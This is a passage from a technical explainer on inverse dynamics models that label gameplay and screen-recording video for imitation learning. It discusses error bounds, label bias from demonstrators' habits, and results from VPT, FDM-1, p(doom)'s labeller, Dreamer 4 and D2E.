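3. The same divergence can be split in another order, taking the action first and then the next state. This gives KL(π* ‖ π̂), the policy's error, plus a remainder that measures how badly the labelled video represents which states follow each action.
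4. A KL divergence is never negative, so the remainder is zero or more. The policy's error is therefore at most the IDM's error. Averaging over the states that demonstrators visit completes the proof.

The remainder can be most of the total. At the fork, the IDM's error is log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits. The policy goes right 66% of the time instead of 70%, an error of only about 0.005 bits, because many of the wrong labels cancel. In every 100 moves, seven moves right are labelled "down" and three moves down are labelled "right". If every player went right, no wrong labels would cancel, so the policy would go right 90% of the time and its error would be the full 0.15 bits.

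If the IDM's error is also smaller than that of a policy cloned directly from the labelled recordings, the policy trained on pseudo-labels must be closer to the demonstrator than the directly cloned one. Morin and colleagues argue from learning theory and experiments that IDMs usually have the smaller error, but this is a tendency, not a theorem like the bound.

The bound also averages over the states that the demonstrators visit, so it limits the error of single decisions in those states but doesn't cover what happens after a policy drifts into states they never visited.

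The hardest condition to satisfy is still that both sets of recordings come from the same behaviour. The bound concerns the IDM's error on the people in the unlabelled video, and a low error on hired players may not carry over to them. The true IDM can itself differ between people, as Bayes' rule shows:

    h*(a | s, s') =             π*(a | s) · p(s' | s, a)
                     ─────────────────────────────────────────────
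                      sum over actions b of  π*(b | s) · p(s' | s, b)

Here p(s'|s,a) is the game's rule for what each action does. If only one action could have led from s to s', the formula gives it a probability of 1, whoever is playing. When several actions could have, their probabilities also depend on how often the player chooses each one. For example, a token against a wall stays where it is whether the player pushes it into the wall or does nothing. A model trained on labels from hired players should therefore work best on other people's video when actions have distinctive effects.

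Morin and colleagues name this condition as a limitation of their work. All their unlabelled data came from demonstrators performing exactly the task in question, so it was more uniform than 70,000 hours of Minecraft video recorded by strangers.

### Predicting the next state costs something

An IDM that helps control a machine relies on a predicted next frame, which may be wrong. Schäfer and colleagues work out how much error the method can tolerate. In the simplest form of their result, which assumes many samples, combining a state predictor with an IDM needs no more demonstrations than behavior cloning as long as the predictor's squared bias does not exceed the variance that the next state explains. In the later conference version, *When Does Predictive Inverse Dynamics Outperform Behavior Cloning?*, they say that prediction adds variance as well as bias.

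The researchers gave the pairing and the cloned policy the same labelled demonstrations and no extra video. In the two-dimensional rooms, the state predictor found the most similar recorded moment and returned the position one step later. Cloning needed about three times as many demonstrations on average, and up to five times as many, to perform as well. The researchers also collected runs from a planning program. Its routes varied less than a person's, which made the next position easier to predict, and the pairing then needed a fifth as many runs to reach 90% of the best score.

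Another experiment used a modern 3D game, *Bleeding Edge*, with a task that required about 36 seconds of precise steering past 11 milestones. The state predictor and inverse dynamics model together reached 87% of the milestones with 15 demonstrations, while behavioural cloning needed 25 to reach 81%. The state predictor was very crude. It picked one recorded run and looked up what came next at the same moment in that run. This works for following a fixed course but would be little use in Minecraft, where every world is different.

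### Robot arms and sixteen small games

The mazes are convenient partly because the answer is known in advance. Morin and colleagues also compared the methods on two simulated manipulation benchmarks. In Push-T, a round tool pushes a T-shaped block into place. LIBERO-10 consists of ten long tasks for a robot arm. They used action labels from 10 demonstrations of Push-T and two of each LIBERO task, about 5% of the available demonstrations, and used all the demonstrations as unlabelled video. Every network, including the cloned policies, first learned to predict this video, so cloning also benefited from it.

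Methods using an IDM beat cloning in most of these comparisons, by an especially large margin on Push-T. Morin and colleagues suggest that the margin is so large there because the action is just the tool's location, which an IDM can find in the later frames. The LIBERO results are harder to interpret because they varied a lot between training runs with the usual output layer, so the team added a version with a simpler one, which did better overall.

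On both benchmarks, labelling did slightly worse than pairing the IDM with a video predictor, though the two are equivalent with unlimited video. Morin and colleagues speculate that the unlabelled set was too small, and that the video predictor generalised somewhat beyond it. The pairing is generally slower to run because it has to generate frames before acting. Morin and colleagues also tested a single trained network that could either choose actions directly or predict the next frames and infer an action from them. Predicting frames first worked as well as choosing actions directly, or better.

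The broadest test used Procgen, a set of 16 simple games in the style of old Atari titles. Each game came with 2.6 million transitions without labels, and the researchers varied how many labelled ones the IDM or the cloned policy received. In nine games, IDM labelling beat cloning by what they call a few orders of magnitude. They presumably mean the number of labels needed for a given score, since the scores themselves are normalised. In the other seven, the gains were modest or absent. (Methods based on latent actions often did better still when labels were scarce.)

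Morin and colleagues then looked for evidence of their two causes in these results. They classed nine games, not necessarily the nine with the large gains, as simple because the character moves only when the player acts. In the remaining seven, something else can move the character: momentum in two, gravity in four, and moving platforms in one. The average gain from labelling was higher in the simple games, as expected if simpler mechanics make an IDM easier to learn.

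To estimate randomness, they trained a policy and an IDM for each game on all 2.6 million labelled transitions, then measured the entropy of each model's predictions. The policy's entropy was higher than the IDM's in all 16 games. Labelling tended to help more in games where the difference was larger, but the correlation was imperfect. Sixteen games are too few to separate the two causes cleanly, especially since they sorted mechanics only into "simple" and "complex".

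The weaker results with momentum and gravity may be partly because the IDM received only two frames, one from before the action and one from after. A character in mid-air keeps rising or falling whether or not the player presses anything, and a single frame doesn't show how fast it was already moving. The IDM therefore can't easily infer how much of the change came from the player. VPT's IDM receives 128 frames and could estimate the speed from earlier ones, so momentum and gravity may be less of a problem for it than these scores suggest.

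## When are the inferred actions wrong, and does it matter?

An IDM can mislabel a frame even after training on unlimited recordings, because some frames fit more than one action. The simplest case is an action with no visible effect, such as walking into a wall or pressing forward and back together.

Sometimes a visible effect has several possible causes. A web page moves up the screen whether the reader turns the mouse wheel or presses an arrow key. In Minecraft's menus, the left mouse button puts down everything the player is holding and the right button puts down a single item, so the two clicks look identical when the player is holding only one item.

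An action's effect can also appear too late to fall within the labeller's window. In Standard Intelligence's example, copied text doesn't appear until it is pasted. If the paste falls outside that window, the copy command looks the same as doing nothing.

The IDM has to output something in all of these cases, and Bayes' rule shows what it will be.

### Where habits come in

The denominator in the earlier Bayes formula is the same for every action, so only the numerator matters for comparing actions. Let π_L be the policy of the people who made the labelled recordings, and p(s'|s,a) the game's rule for what each action does. For a well-trained IDM,

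    IDM(a | s, s')  is proportional to  p(s' | s, a) · π_L(a | s)

Dividing the result for action a by the result for action b gives the odds between them:

    IDM(a | s, s')     p(s' | s, a)     π_L(a | s)
    ──────────────  =  ────────────  ×  ──────────
    IDM(b | s, s')     p(s' | s, b)     π_L(b | s)

The first ratio on the right measures how much better a explains the frames than b does. The second measures how much more often the recorded players chose a than b. If a and b explain the frames equally well, the first ratio is 1 and the IDM's prediction depends only on how often the recorded players chose each action, even when the video shows someone else.

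This qualifies Baker and colleagues' view that any labelled play is suitable for training an IDM. Their extra tree-chopping sessions do no harm when the frames show whether a player is attacking, but otherwise they make the IDM more likely to label a frame "attack".

A longer window adds evidence, but some of that evidence also depends on people's habits. Later frames show both how the game responded to an action and what the person chose to do next. An IDM may infer a copy command from a paste a minute later partly because the people in its training recordings usually pasted soon after copying. It would be less accurate for someone who tends to wait longer before pasting.

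The habits can also come from a program. *Watch and Learn* (2026), a project that labels videos of people using computers, collected training examples with a program that browsed web pages by itself. Its designers set the program's mix of actions at about 45% clicks, 20% scrolls, 15% cursor movements, 10% releases of the mouse button, 8% typing and 2% waiting. These percentages take the place of π_L. Suppose one click in ten lands on something that doesn't respond. Clicks that change nothing then make up 4.5% of the examples, and waits only 2%. When a page looks the same before and after an action, the labeller should therefore favour "click" over "wait" by more than two to one, even though a person reading an article is usually just waiting.

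### Two keys that look the same

Suppose a game has two keys for closing a door, A and B, and pressing either one looks the same on screen. The recorded players press A 90% of the time, while the people in the web videos press each key half the time. For every closing door, the IDM gives A a 90% probability and B 10%.

In a set of 1,000 filmed doors, 500 might be closed with each key, while the IDM gives A a probability of 90% and B 10% for every door. Baker and colleagues' training objective draws each label at random from these probabilities, so about 900 doors get the label A and 100 get B, and the clone learns to press A 90% of the time. Torabi and colleagues' BCO used the most likely action, so all 1,000 doors would get the label A and the clone would never press B. With either method, the videos don't affect how the clone chooses between the keys, so more video would give the same percentages.

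(Morin and colleagues write the labelling objective without a random draw, training the policy on the IDM's full set of probabilities. On average, this is equivalent to sampling.)

An accuracy test on held-out recordings of the same players would not reveal the problem. On those recordings, the most likely label is right 90% of the time and a sampled label is right 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). On the web videos, both are right 50% of the time, but nobody can measure this without action logs.

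Label accuracy is also a poor guide to which method gives the better clone. If the people in the videos pressed A 90% of the time, like the recorded players, most-likely labels would be more accurate than sampled ones (90% against 82%), but the clone would press A every time. With sampled labels, for every 1,000 doors, about 90 A presses would be labelled B and about 90 B presses would be labelled A. These mistakes cancel, so the clone would press A as often as people do.

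The frames usually provide some evidence about which key was pressed. For example, the door might tend to swing a little faster with A. The table shows how often the clone presses A if the people in the videos use both keys equally and the recorded players still press A 90% of the time.

| How often the frames point to the right key | Clone presses A, sampled labels | Clone presses A, most-likely labels |
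|---|---|---|
| 50% (no evidence) | 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 86% | 100% |
| 95% | 66% | 50% |
| 99% | 54% | 50% |

In the second row, frames that point to A multiply the odds of A by three and the habit multiplies them by nine, giving odds of 27 to 1, or a probability of 96%. When the frames point to B, the odds still favour A by 3 to 1, or 75%. The frames point each way half the time, so the average probability of A is 86%. The most likely label is A in both cases. Once the frames are right more than 90% of the time, they outweigh the habit, and the most likely label becomes B whenever they point to B.

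In principle, a labeller could correct its assumption that people press A 90% of the time. If the frames indicate A in half of the videos, and they are equally reliable for both keys, then people must be pressing A half the time. The labeller could replace 90% with 50% and label everything again. VPT's method doesn't include this step, and the correction is impossible when the two keys' effects look identical, because every mixture of A and B produces the same video.

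Confusing the two keys is harmless if they do the same thing. The clone presses the wrong key, but the door still closes and the game continues as it would have.

Now suppose B also locks the door, which makes no visible difference until monsters arrive at night. The people in the videos locked the door half the time, but the clone locks it one time in ten, or never. And if those people always locked it before going to sleep, the clone cannot learn that habit from the labels unless the recorded players shared it.

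The copy command is a realistic example of this problem. If the labeller marks it as "no action", the policy learns to paste without copying first, and pastes whatever was already on the clipboard.

Evidence from outside the video frames can sometimes help. AutoCue, a 2026 system by Guo, Zhang and colleagues, infers mouse and keyboard actions in software tutorials to add visual cues for viewers. It gives a multimodal language model the changes between frames, a transcript of the narration, and typical interaction patterns from the software's official documentation. If the narrator tells viewers to hold Shift while dragging, the transcript can reveal a key press that isn't visible in the frames. But most game footage has no such instructions, and the narrator may be talking about something else.

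### Footage unlike the recordings

The formula assumes that an action has the same effect in the labelled recordings and in the web videos. Differences in settings and editing can break this assumption.

Mouse sensitivity is one of the easier problems to avoid. A video shows how far the player's view turned but not how far the hand moved, which depends on the player's sensitivity setting. VPT's mouse labels describe the turn, so they remain correct when the sensitivity changes. If they described the hand movement instead, a change in sensitivity would make them wrong by a constant factor.

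The IDM still has to infer the turn from how far the picture shifts, which also depends on the field of view. OpenAI fixed the field of view at 70 degrees for the hired players, but people on the web can choose their own. At 90 degrees, a small turn shifts the centre of the picture only about 70% as far as it does at 70 degrees. An IDM that relied on this shift alone would label a 10-degree turn as about 7 degrees.

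Editing can leave the IDM with no correct action to infer. If a video cuts from one part of a walk to another, the view may suddenly turn or jump forward without any key press or mouse movement. VPT's filter judged individual frames, so it could detect a logo in the corner but not a cut between two clean frames. The list of banned words removed time-lapse videos only if the title or description contained that word. In footage running at double speed, every turn would look twice as fast as it was.

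Poor picture quality can also hide evidence of the action. Microsoft's *Temporal Augmentations for Streamed Video Games* accompanies a 2026 imitation-learning study that added artificial pixelation, blur and ghosting to training footage to mimic common streaming faults. The study tests whether this makes game-playing agents more robust and reduces the number of demonstrations they need. The same treatment could be useful for an IDM, but Baker and colleagues did not add blur or pixelation to their training clips.

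### Combinations nobody pressed

The separate output heads of VPT's IDM can cause errors when two different actions would explain the frames well, but not when the frames identify a single action.

Suppose an item jumps from a Minecraft player's inventory to the row of quick-access slots. Based on the frames, there is a 60% chance that the player held Shift and clicked, and a 40% chance that the player pressed a number key. The heads assign 60% to Shift, 60% to the click and 40% to the number key, but their output doesn't show that Shift and the click occur together.

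If each head's label is a separate random draw, the chance of getting Shift and the click without the number key is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. The chance of getting the number key alone is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%. The other 72% of labels are combinations that fit neither explanation, such as Shift alone or all three together.

Taking the most likely answer from each head gives Shift and the click, which is at least a possible action, but this method can also fail. If the player pressed one of three keys and each is equally likely, every head gives its key a probability of one third. The most likely answer from each is then "not pressed", so the label is a null action, and VPT would delete the frame from the policy's training data.

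OpenAI's policy chooses its keys together, but it still learns to produce combinations that nobody pressed if the labels contain them. The policy also has no option for pressing forward and back together, so a label containing both has to be changed before training.

### Which errors average out

Some mistakes depend on accidental details, such as an animal walking past or a patch of glare. Suppose everyone turns right at a certain junction, but the IDM labels one visit in ten "left" because of such details. If the policy trains on one visit, its only label has a 10% chance of being wrong. With three visits, the chance that most of the labels are wrong falls to 2.8%, and with nine it is below 0.1%. With enough visits, a policy that always takes its most probable action will therefore almost certainly turn right.

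A policy that samples its actions still turns left about one time in ten, because it has learned how often each label occurs, including the wrong ones. More data therefore removes the uncertainty about which label is most common, but it doesn't remove the wrong labels.

Random errors in mouse-movement labels can cancel more completely. If the errors average zero, the mean of 100 independent labels typically has a tenth of the error of a single label. The field-of-view error doesn't cancel, because every 10-degree turn in that player's videos is labelled as about 7 degrees.

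An IDM is a fixed function, so identical frames always produce the same probabilities. Across a thousand hours of video from a channel with an unusual field of view, it will make the same mistake many times. Fixing this requires training the IDM on more varied labelled recordings, giving it better inputs, or correcting its labels.

The policy can make up for some systematic errors while it plays. If it turns too little towards a tree, the next frame shows that it isn't facing the tree yet, and it can keep turning. But it gets no such feedback when it leaves a door unlocked.

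### A labeller for screen recordings

Desktop work is a useful test because it involves many shortcuts and actions with little visible effect. *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts*, from the research group p(doom), describes a labeller for desktop recordings. The group fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an open model that processes text and images, on macOS screen recordings paired with the operating system's input logs. They used LoRA, which trains small additions to a network instead of all its weights.

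The model receives ten screenshots, taken a fifth of a second apart, and writes a list of actions as text. It writes a shortcut such as Cmd+S as a unit, so its prediction of S can depend on the Cmd before it. This avoids the problem with VPT's separate heads. The model also expresses cursor movements as fractions of the screen's width and height, which removes the effect of mouse sensitivity.

The ten screenshots cover about two seconds, so most copied text will not reappear before the last one. Slow programs can cause timing errors too. p(doom)'s labelling rule assigns an action to the last frame before its effect appears. If a program takes a second to respond to a click, the rule puts the click about five frames late.

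The group tested the model on 44 manually verified five-second clips of ordinary desktop work, less than four minutes of video in total, taken from ten recordings. The annotators also marked whether each key press, click and scroll could be recognised from the video. They classed 479 as visible, 21 as possible to infer, 25 as ambiguous (for example, because the person could have scrolled with either the mouse or the keyboard) and 24 as impossible to predict.

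The scores by action type count only the visible and inferable actions. They leave out 49 of the 549 marked actions (9%), the ones where a labeller would rely most on habit. The table gives F1 scores, which penalise both missed and invented actions.

| Model | All actions | Key presses | Clicks | Cursor movement | Scrolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned labeller | 0.787 | 0.791 | 0.598 | 0.857 | 0.447 |
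| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.740 | 0.826 | 0.726 | 0.760 | 0.337 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.709 | 0.821 | 0.714 | 0.669 | 0.392 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.360 | 0.409 | 0.449 | 0.334 | 0.127 |

Fine-tuning more than doubled the overall score of the small Qwen model. But the two larger general-purpose models, which had no special training for this task, were better at identifying key presses and clicks. The fine-tuned Qwen model came first overall because of its scores on cursor movement and scrolling. With so few clips, its lead of 0.047 over Gemini could easily be due to chance.

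p(doom)'s summary of the model gives a higher overall F1 of 0.86, also on 44 clips. The figures for the direction of cursor movement differ even more. The summary reports a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means perfect agreement, while the more detailed results give 0.643. The detailed results count missed movements as zero, but the model missed only 8% of them, so this rule can't explain the whole difference. The lower figures are the safer guide to how the model performs.

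p(doom) warns that the labeller can miss actions that leave no visual evidence, or invent ones that never happened. Its estimates of timing, cursor distance and scrolling distance can also be noisy.

The labeller can also confuse Cmd with Ctrl, because its training data came only from Macs. Pasted text looks much the same on either system, but a Mac user presses Cmd+V and a Windows user presses Ctrl+V. If the labeller marks a Windows user's paste as Cmd+V, the label is wrong about what the person pressed but correct for a policy that will run on a Mac. A policy that runs on Windows would learn a shortcut that doesn't paste.

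## How much labelled data and how much video does the method need?

OpenAI paid for every hour of labelled play, whereas other people had already recorded the web video. Baker and colleagues ran separate experiments to vary the labelled hours used to train the IDM and the hours of play used to train the policy.

### Labelled hours

In the first experiment, the team trained several IDMs on increasing amounts of contractor play and used each one to label the same 3,000 hours of web video. They then trained a new policy on each labelled set by behavioural cloning and counted the items it gathered and crafted in the game.

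The policies crafted nothing when the IDM was trained on less than 10 hours of labelled play, and they made crafting tables only with 50 hours or more. Crafting increased quickly up to about 100 hours and then levelled off, and the remaining differences were probably due to chance. The IDM kept getting more accurate with more labelled play, but past 100 hours this made no noticeable difference to the policies.

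A hundred hours contains 7.2 million labelled frames, so the common keys appear many times. This experiment hardly tested rarer actions, because its 3,000 hours of footage came from the first five minutes of videos whose descriptions contained phrases such as "from scratch" or "new world". Players at that stage are mostly chopping wood and making their first tools, so an IDM could label this footage well and still do badly when players use furnaces or boats. Baker and colleagues think 100 hours would probably have been enough for the VPT foundation model too, but they didn't relabel the full 70,000 hours to check.

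The paper gives several costs for the labelled play, and they are easy to confuse. The contractors earned $20 an hour.

| Contractor play | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Enough for an IDM, judging by the experiment above | 100 | $2,000 |
| Used for the IDM that labelled the web video | 1,962 | about $40,000 |
| Behind all the published results | about 4,500 | about $90,000 |
| Everything recorded during the project | not given | about $160,000 |

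The third row includes 420 hours of house-building, which cost about $8,000, and sessions recorded only to measure how quickly people play. The last row adds recordings the team didn't use because of software bugs or abandoned ideas. The $2,000 figure is therefore an estimate of what a repeat might cost, while OpenAI actually paid its players $160,000. At the same hourly rate, 70,000 hours of labelled play would have cost $1.4 million.

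None of these figures includes the cost of computing.

### Hours of video

In the second experiment, the team trained policies on between one hour and the full 70,000 hours of play. Policies trained on more data collected more logs and crafted more. In zero-shot play, only policies trained on more than 5,000 hours made crafting tables.

The team also fine-tuned each policy on the house-building recordings. After fine-tuning, the policy trained on the full set made crafting tables and wooden tools at rates orders of magnitude higher than the policies trained on small sets, and it was the only one that made stone tools.

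However, the policies also differed in the source of their labels and, in one case, in model size. Those trained on up to 1,000 hours used contractor recordings with the true actions, while those trained on 5,000 hours or more used web video with pseudo-labels. All had 71 million parameters except the last, the VPT foundation model, which had 0.5 billion.

The switch to web video probably makes the benefit of more data look smaller than it is. The small sets had true labels, and their footage came from the same game engine as the test. The large sets lacked both advantages and still produced better policies. (The contractors may also have played differently from people on the web, which could have helped or hurt.)

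The final model's larger size is harder to account for because, as described earlier, the smallest policy played best zero-shot and the largest played best after training on house-building. The experiment therefore probably understates how well a model trained on the full set can play zero-shot, while the larger network may have contributed to the stone tools along with the extra video.

### Why the loss rose while play stayed the same

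The number of hours needed also depends on how many times the policy can usefully train on the same video. The VPT foundation model made 30 passes through the web video. After the seventh, it began to get worse at predicting the contractors' actions, but it did not get worse at playing.

Baker and colleagues' explanation was that the policy had become too used to the look of web video. They found some support for this when they trained policies of three sizes on the house-building recordings and tested them on the separate recordings used for the IDM. Within a few training steps, all three predicted the logged actions much better, and the largest went from worst to best.

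A few training steps aren't enough to learn Minecraft from scratch, so the policies must already have learned most of what they needed. But those steps also trained them on how contractors play, so the test can't show whether the policies were adjusting to different images or to different playing habits.

The way the loss is calculated may be another reason. If the probability that the policy gives to the logged action falls from 20% to 5%, the loss on that frame nearly doubles, from 1.6 to 3.0. This may make no difference in the game, since a policy that walks round the left side of a pond still reaches the trees, even if the contractor went right.

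The later passes also helped. Although zero-shot play stopped improving about a third of the way through training, later versions of the model generally crafted more after the team fine-tuned them for house-building. The team would have missed this improvement if it had stopped after seven passes because of the contractor loss.

### FDM-1 and 11 million hours of screen recordings

Standard Intelligence applied the recipe to general computer use in February 2026 with FDM-1. Unlike Minecraft, which has one set of controls, a computer has many programs with their own menus and shortcuts. Contractors recorded 40,000 hours of computer use with the actions logged, about 20 times as many labelled hours as VPT used. At OpenAI's rate, these recordings would have cost $800,000. The company trained an IDM on them and then used it to label 11 million hours of screen video.

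The company says at the top of its announcement that it trained the model on its 11-million-hour dataset. But further down, it says that it used videos from "a portion" of the dataset, and it doesn't say how large that portion was.

FDM-1's video encoder compresses about 100 minutes of video, at 30 frames a second, into a million tokens (the units the model processes), or between five and six tokens per frame. At that rate, the whole collection would come to about 6.6 trillion tokens. According to the company, existing vision-language models use a million tokens for a single minute of video, so they would need about 660 trillion for the same collection.

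The labeller is a masked diffusion model, which learns by predicting actions that have been hidden from it. To label a new video, it fills in the actions over several rounds:

1. The software places a blank after each frame where the action should go.
2. The model looks at all the frames, including later ones, and estimates the probability of each possible action for every blank.
3. The software fills in the predictions with the highest confidence and leaves the rest blank.
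4. The model runs again with the filled-in actions as part of its input. The schedule has 16 rounds, by the end of which no blanks remain.

This addresses the problem with VPT's separate output heads, which can combine parts of two different explanations. Suppose a "K" appears in a document, and the person could equally have pressed the key in either of two neighbouring time slots. If a model gives each slot a 50% chance and draws the two labels independently, it produces one K only half the time, two a quarter of the time, and none a quarter of the time.

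The masked diffusion model can leave both slots blank while it labels easier actions. Once it has put a K in the first slot, it can use that in the next round and leave the second slot empty. It can still go wrong if it fills both slots in the same round, but it tends to leave uncertain actions until later rounds, when fewer blanks remain.

Standard Intelligence says that typos were extremely common when it tried a non-causal model with ordinary cross-entropy training. A team member explained on Hacker News that the company changed methods because a video can have several correct labellings, and the model has to generate a consistent one. The company also found that its non-causal labeller overfitted much more slowly than causal models, so it makes better use of a limited set of recordings. It hasn't published error rates for any of these methods.

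### Pseudo-labels against contractor data

Standard Intelligence compared policies trained on contractor recordings with policies trained on pseudo-labelled video. It used its own tests, with 5,000 attempts per task for each saved version of a policy. The policies trained on pseudo-labelled video did better at hitting targets with the mouse, manipulating interface elements and completing a symbolic memory task. On typing and verbal tasks, they kept improving, but more slowly than those trained on contractor recordings.

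The company attributes the slower progress to noise in the IDM's labels and is considering mixing the two kinds of data. Noise is a plausible cause, since one wrong letter spoils a word, while a slightly wrong mouse movement can be corrected on the next frame. But the contractors' recordings differ from the collected videos in content as well as in labels. If the contractors typed more than the people in the videos did, their recordings would be better for learning to type even if the IDM made no mistakes.

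A cleaner test would train two policies on the same contractor footage, one with the logged actions and one with labels from an IDM that had never trained on that footage. Standard Intelligence doesn't report such a test. Its comparison also covers only early training, because the contractor runs stopped once they began repeating their data.

The company also tested how much new labelled data FDM-1 needs for an unfamiliar task. An employee steered a car around San Francisco with arrow keys for about 45 minutes, and the team fine-tuned the model on the recording. FDM-1 started with 50% accuracy at predicting whether the driver pressed left, right or neither, well above a model with the same video encoder but no training on computer use. The 50% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the driver pressed neither key, because if that was half the time, a model that always predicted "neither"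 would score the same. After fine-tuning, FDM-1 steered the car around a block, but it did not control the brake or accelerator.

All of this is Standard Intelligence's own account, and nobody appears to have published an independent test of FDM-1. Readers on Hacker News asked for comparisons with other models and for the numbers behind the choice of labeller. The company provided neither in its replies, where it described the work as "super early" and acknowledged that the IDM has trouble with shortcuts specific to one program.

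Standard Intelligence has since raised $75 million (SiliconANGLE, *Standard Intelligence raises $75M to develop efficient computer use models*, 2026). The company claims in *A Brief Fundraising Update* that FDM-1 has moved computer use from being limited by data to being limited by computing power. The amount of video may no longer be a limit, but the slower progress on typing suggests that label quality still can be.

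### Is there a right ratio?

The projects used very different amounts of video for each labelled hour.

| Project | Labelled hours | Unlabelled hours | Unlabelled per labelled hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT foundation model | 1,962 | about 70,000 | 36 |
| VPT's experiment, where gains levelled off | 100 | about 3,000 | 30 |
| FDM-1 | 40,000 | up to 11 million | up to 275 |

These ratios reflect the data each team had, and there's little reason to treat any of them as a target. The labelled hours have to cover the effects of the controls. Once they do, the same IDM can label 3,000 or 3 million hours of similar footage. More labelled hours are needed when the new footage contains programs, settings or actions that the labelled recordings didn't cover.

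This is probably why FDM-1 used so many more labelled hours than VPT. But Standard Intelligence hasn't published how its results change with the size of the labelled set, so 40,000 hours may be far more than it needed, or too few for unusual programs.

### Would the labelled hours do more in a world model?

Baker and colleagues' main argument for their method was that contractor recordings are more useful for training an IDM than for training a policy directly. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) reports results that challenge this, obtained with 2,541 hours of OpenAI's contractor recordings and no web video.

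Dreamer 4 is built around a world model, which predicts the next frame of video from earlier frames and an action. The researchers first train it to predict the contractors' video, then train it to also choose actions and predict rewards. Finally, they improve the policy by reinforcement learning inside video generated by the world model, without interacting with the real game.

Hafner and colleagues ran each agent for 1,000 hour-long episodes. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which it obtained each item.

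| Item | VPT, early-game version | Cloning, no task given | Cloning, task given | World model, then cloning | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 84.3 | 71.4 | 97.3 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Crafting table | 4.7 | 63.8 | 93.5 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 0 | 33.8 | 86.5 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Stone pickaxe | 0 | 8.8 | 53.8 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

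The first two columns are the most comparable because neither policy received a task. The cloned policy trained only on contractor play, yet it made a crafting table in 64% of episodes, compared with 5% for VPT. The agents in the other columns also received the researchers' list of steps, such as collecting logs, making planks and placing a crafting table, which VPT had no way to use.

Training first on video prediction raised the success rate for stone pickaxes from 54% to 89%. Practice inside the world model added little to that rate, but it raised the rate for iron pickaxes from 17% to 29% and produced the only diamonds.

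The comparison favoured the cloned policy over VPT in several ways. The cloned policy trained only on stretches of play in which contractors completed one of the 20 tasks the researchers had chosen as steps towards a diamond. It received images of 640 by 360 pixels, while VPT received 128 by 128. It also trained on footage made with OpenAI's recorder, so it avoided a problem VPT may have had in moving from web video to a slightly different picture.

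The choice of VPT model also matters. The early-game version had extra training on the 3,000 hours of web video showing players in new worlds. Baker and colleagues had a stronger version that was fine-tuned on the contractors' house-building and made wooden and stone tools. Hafner and colleagues left out this stronger version, so the zeros in the first column don't show the best results achieved with web video and imitation.

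The two papers' figures for the VPT foundation model are also hard to reconcile. Baker and colleagues measured an average of 0.19 crafting tables per hour-long episode, while Hafner and colleagues found at least one table in only 1.7% of episodes. If VPT played equally well in both tests, the successful episodes would have averaged about 11 tables each. More likely, it played worse in the later test, perhaps because the setup differed.

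Hafner and colleagues say that Dreamer 4 used 100 times less data than VPT. They count all 270,000 hours of video that OpenAI's search found, but the VPT foundation model trained on the 70,000 hours left after filtering, so the difference is closer to 28 times.

These corrections narrow the gap but don't reverse the result. Someone who already has 2,500 labelled hours of relevant play can make substantial progress without web video. Baker and colleagues' policies, trained on up to 1,000 hours of contractor play, made no crafting tables zero-shot. The later policy had two and a half times as many hours to draw on, but selecting the relevant stretches may have mattered just as much.

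With only 100 labelled hours, the choice is less clear. Hafner and colleagues tested this for the world model's predictions, though not for a policy. They trained on video from the full 2,541 hours but supplied the actions for only some of it, using a learned placeholder elsewhere. They then measured how closely the model's next 16 frames matched the real video. On a scale where 0% is a model trained without actions and 100% is a model trained with all of them, the results were:

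| Hours with actions | Pixel accuracy (PSNR) | Structural similarity (SSIM) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 75% |
| 100 | 85% | 100% |

The world model therefore learned most of what the controls do from about as many labelled hours as VPT's IDM needed. This makes sense, because both have to learn how actions change the picture. In another experiment, the model had action labels only for video of Minecraft's ordinary world. It also trained on unlabelled video of the Nether and the End, two dimensions that look very different. In those dimensions it still achieved 76% on the first measure and 80% on the second.

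But 16 frames last less than a second, and a policy has to choose actions as well as predict their results. Dreamer 4's policy learned its actions from the full labelled set. All the unlabelled video also came from OpenAI's contractors, who used the same recorder and graphics settings. Hafner and colleagues leave training on general internet video to future work, so they haven't shown that a world model could replace VPT's IDM when only 100 labelled hours and a large collection of web video are available.

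## Can one model label many games and programs?

VPT's IDM could label only Minecraft video. It had an output for each of the 20 keys and buttons that players use, and it had learned what each one does in that game. Pressing W moves the player forward in Minecraft and many other games, but it types a letter in a spreadsheet.

A labeller for many programs needs to cover the whole keyboard, and for office software it also has to recover typed text. It has to handle long stretches without input, because people often stop to read for several seconds. If its labels describe hand movements rather than how the view turns, it also needs each person's mouse sensitivity.

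### Events instead of ticks

VPT's IDM outputs an action for every twentieth of a second, even when the player does nothing. *D2E* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2025) trained a labeller, the Generalist-IDM, that outputs only events. An event is a key press, a key release or a mouse action, with its time to the nearest hundredth of a second. If a player holds down W for two seconds, VPT's IDM outputs "W is down" 40 times, while the Generalist-IDM outputs "press W" and then, two seconds later, "release W". The Generalist-IDM has a code for every key that Windows recognises, so it doesn't need a separate list of keys for each game.

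The Generalist-IDM works through a video much as a language model writes text:

1. The software gives the model the next frame.
2. The model writes events one at a time, and each becomes part of the input for the next.
3. When the model predicts an event that falls after the following frame, the software discards that event, adds the following frame and repeats step 2.

The model receives its own earlier labels as input, so it can take into account that the W key is already down. But wrong labels also become part of that input.

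So far this describes a policy. Choi and colleagues turn it into an IDM by moving the recorded actions later in the sequence by a fixed time τ, so that the model sees a little of what followed each action before it has to predict it:

    p(a_t | o_1, ..., o_{t+τ}, a_1, ..., a_{t-1})

They set τ to 100 milliseconds, or two frames at 20 frames a second. VPT's IDM had at least 1.6 seconds of future video for nearly all its labels.

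Fourteen people recorded 335 hours of play in 31 games within a month. The team used 259 of these hours, from 20 games, to train and test the labeller. The labeller started from InternVL3-1B, a model for images and text. The team spent about $800 on computing.

### A tenth of a second of future

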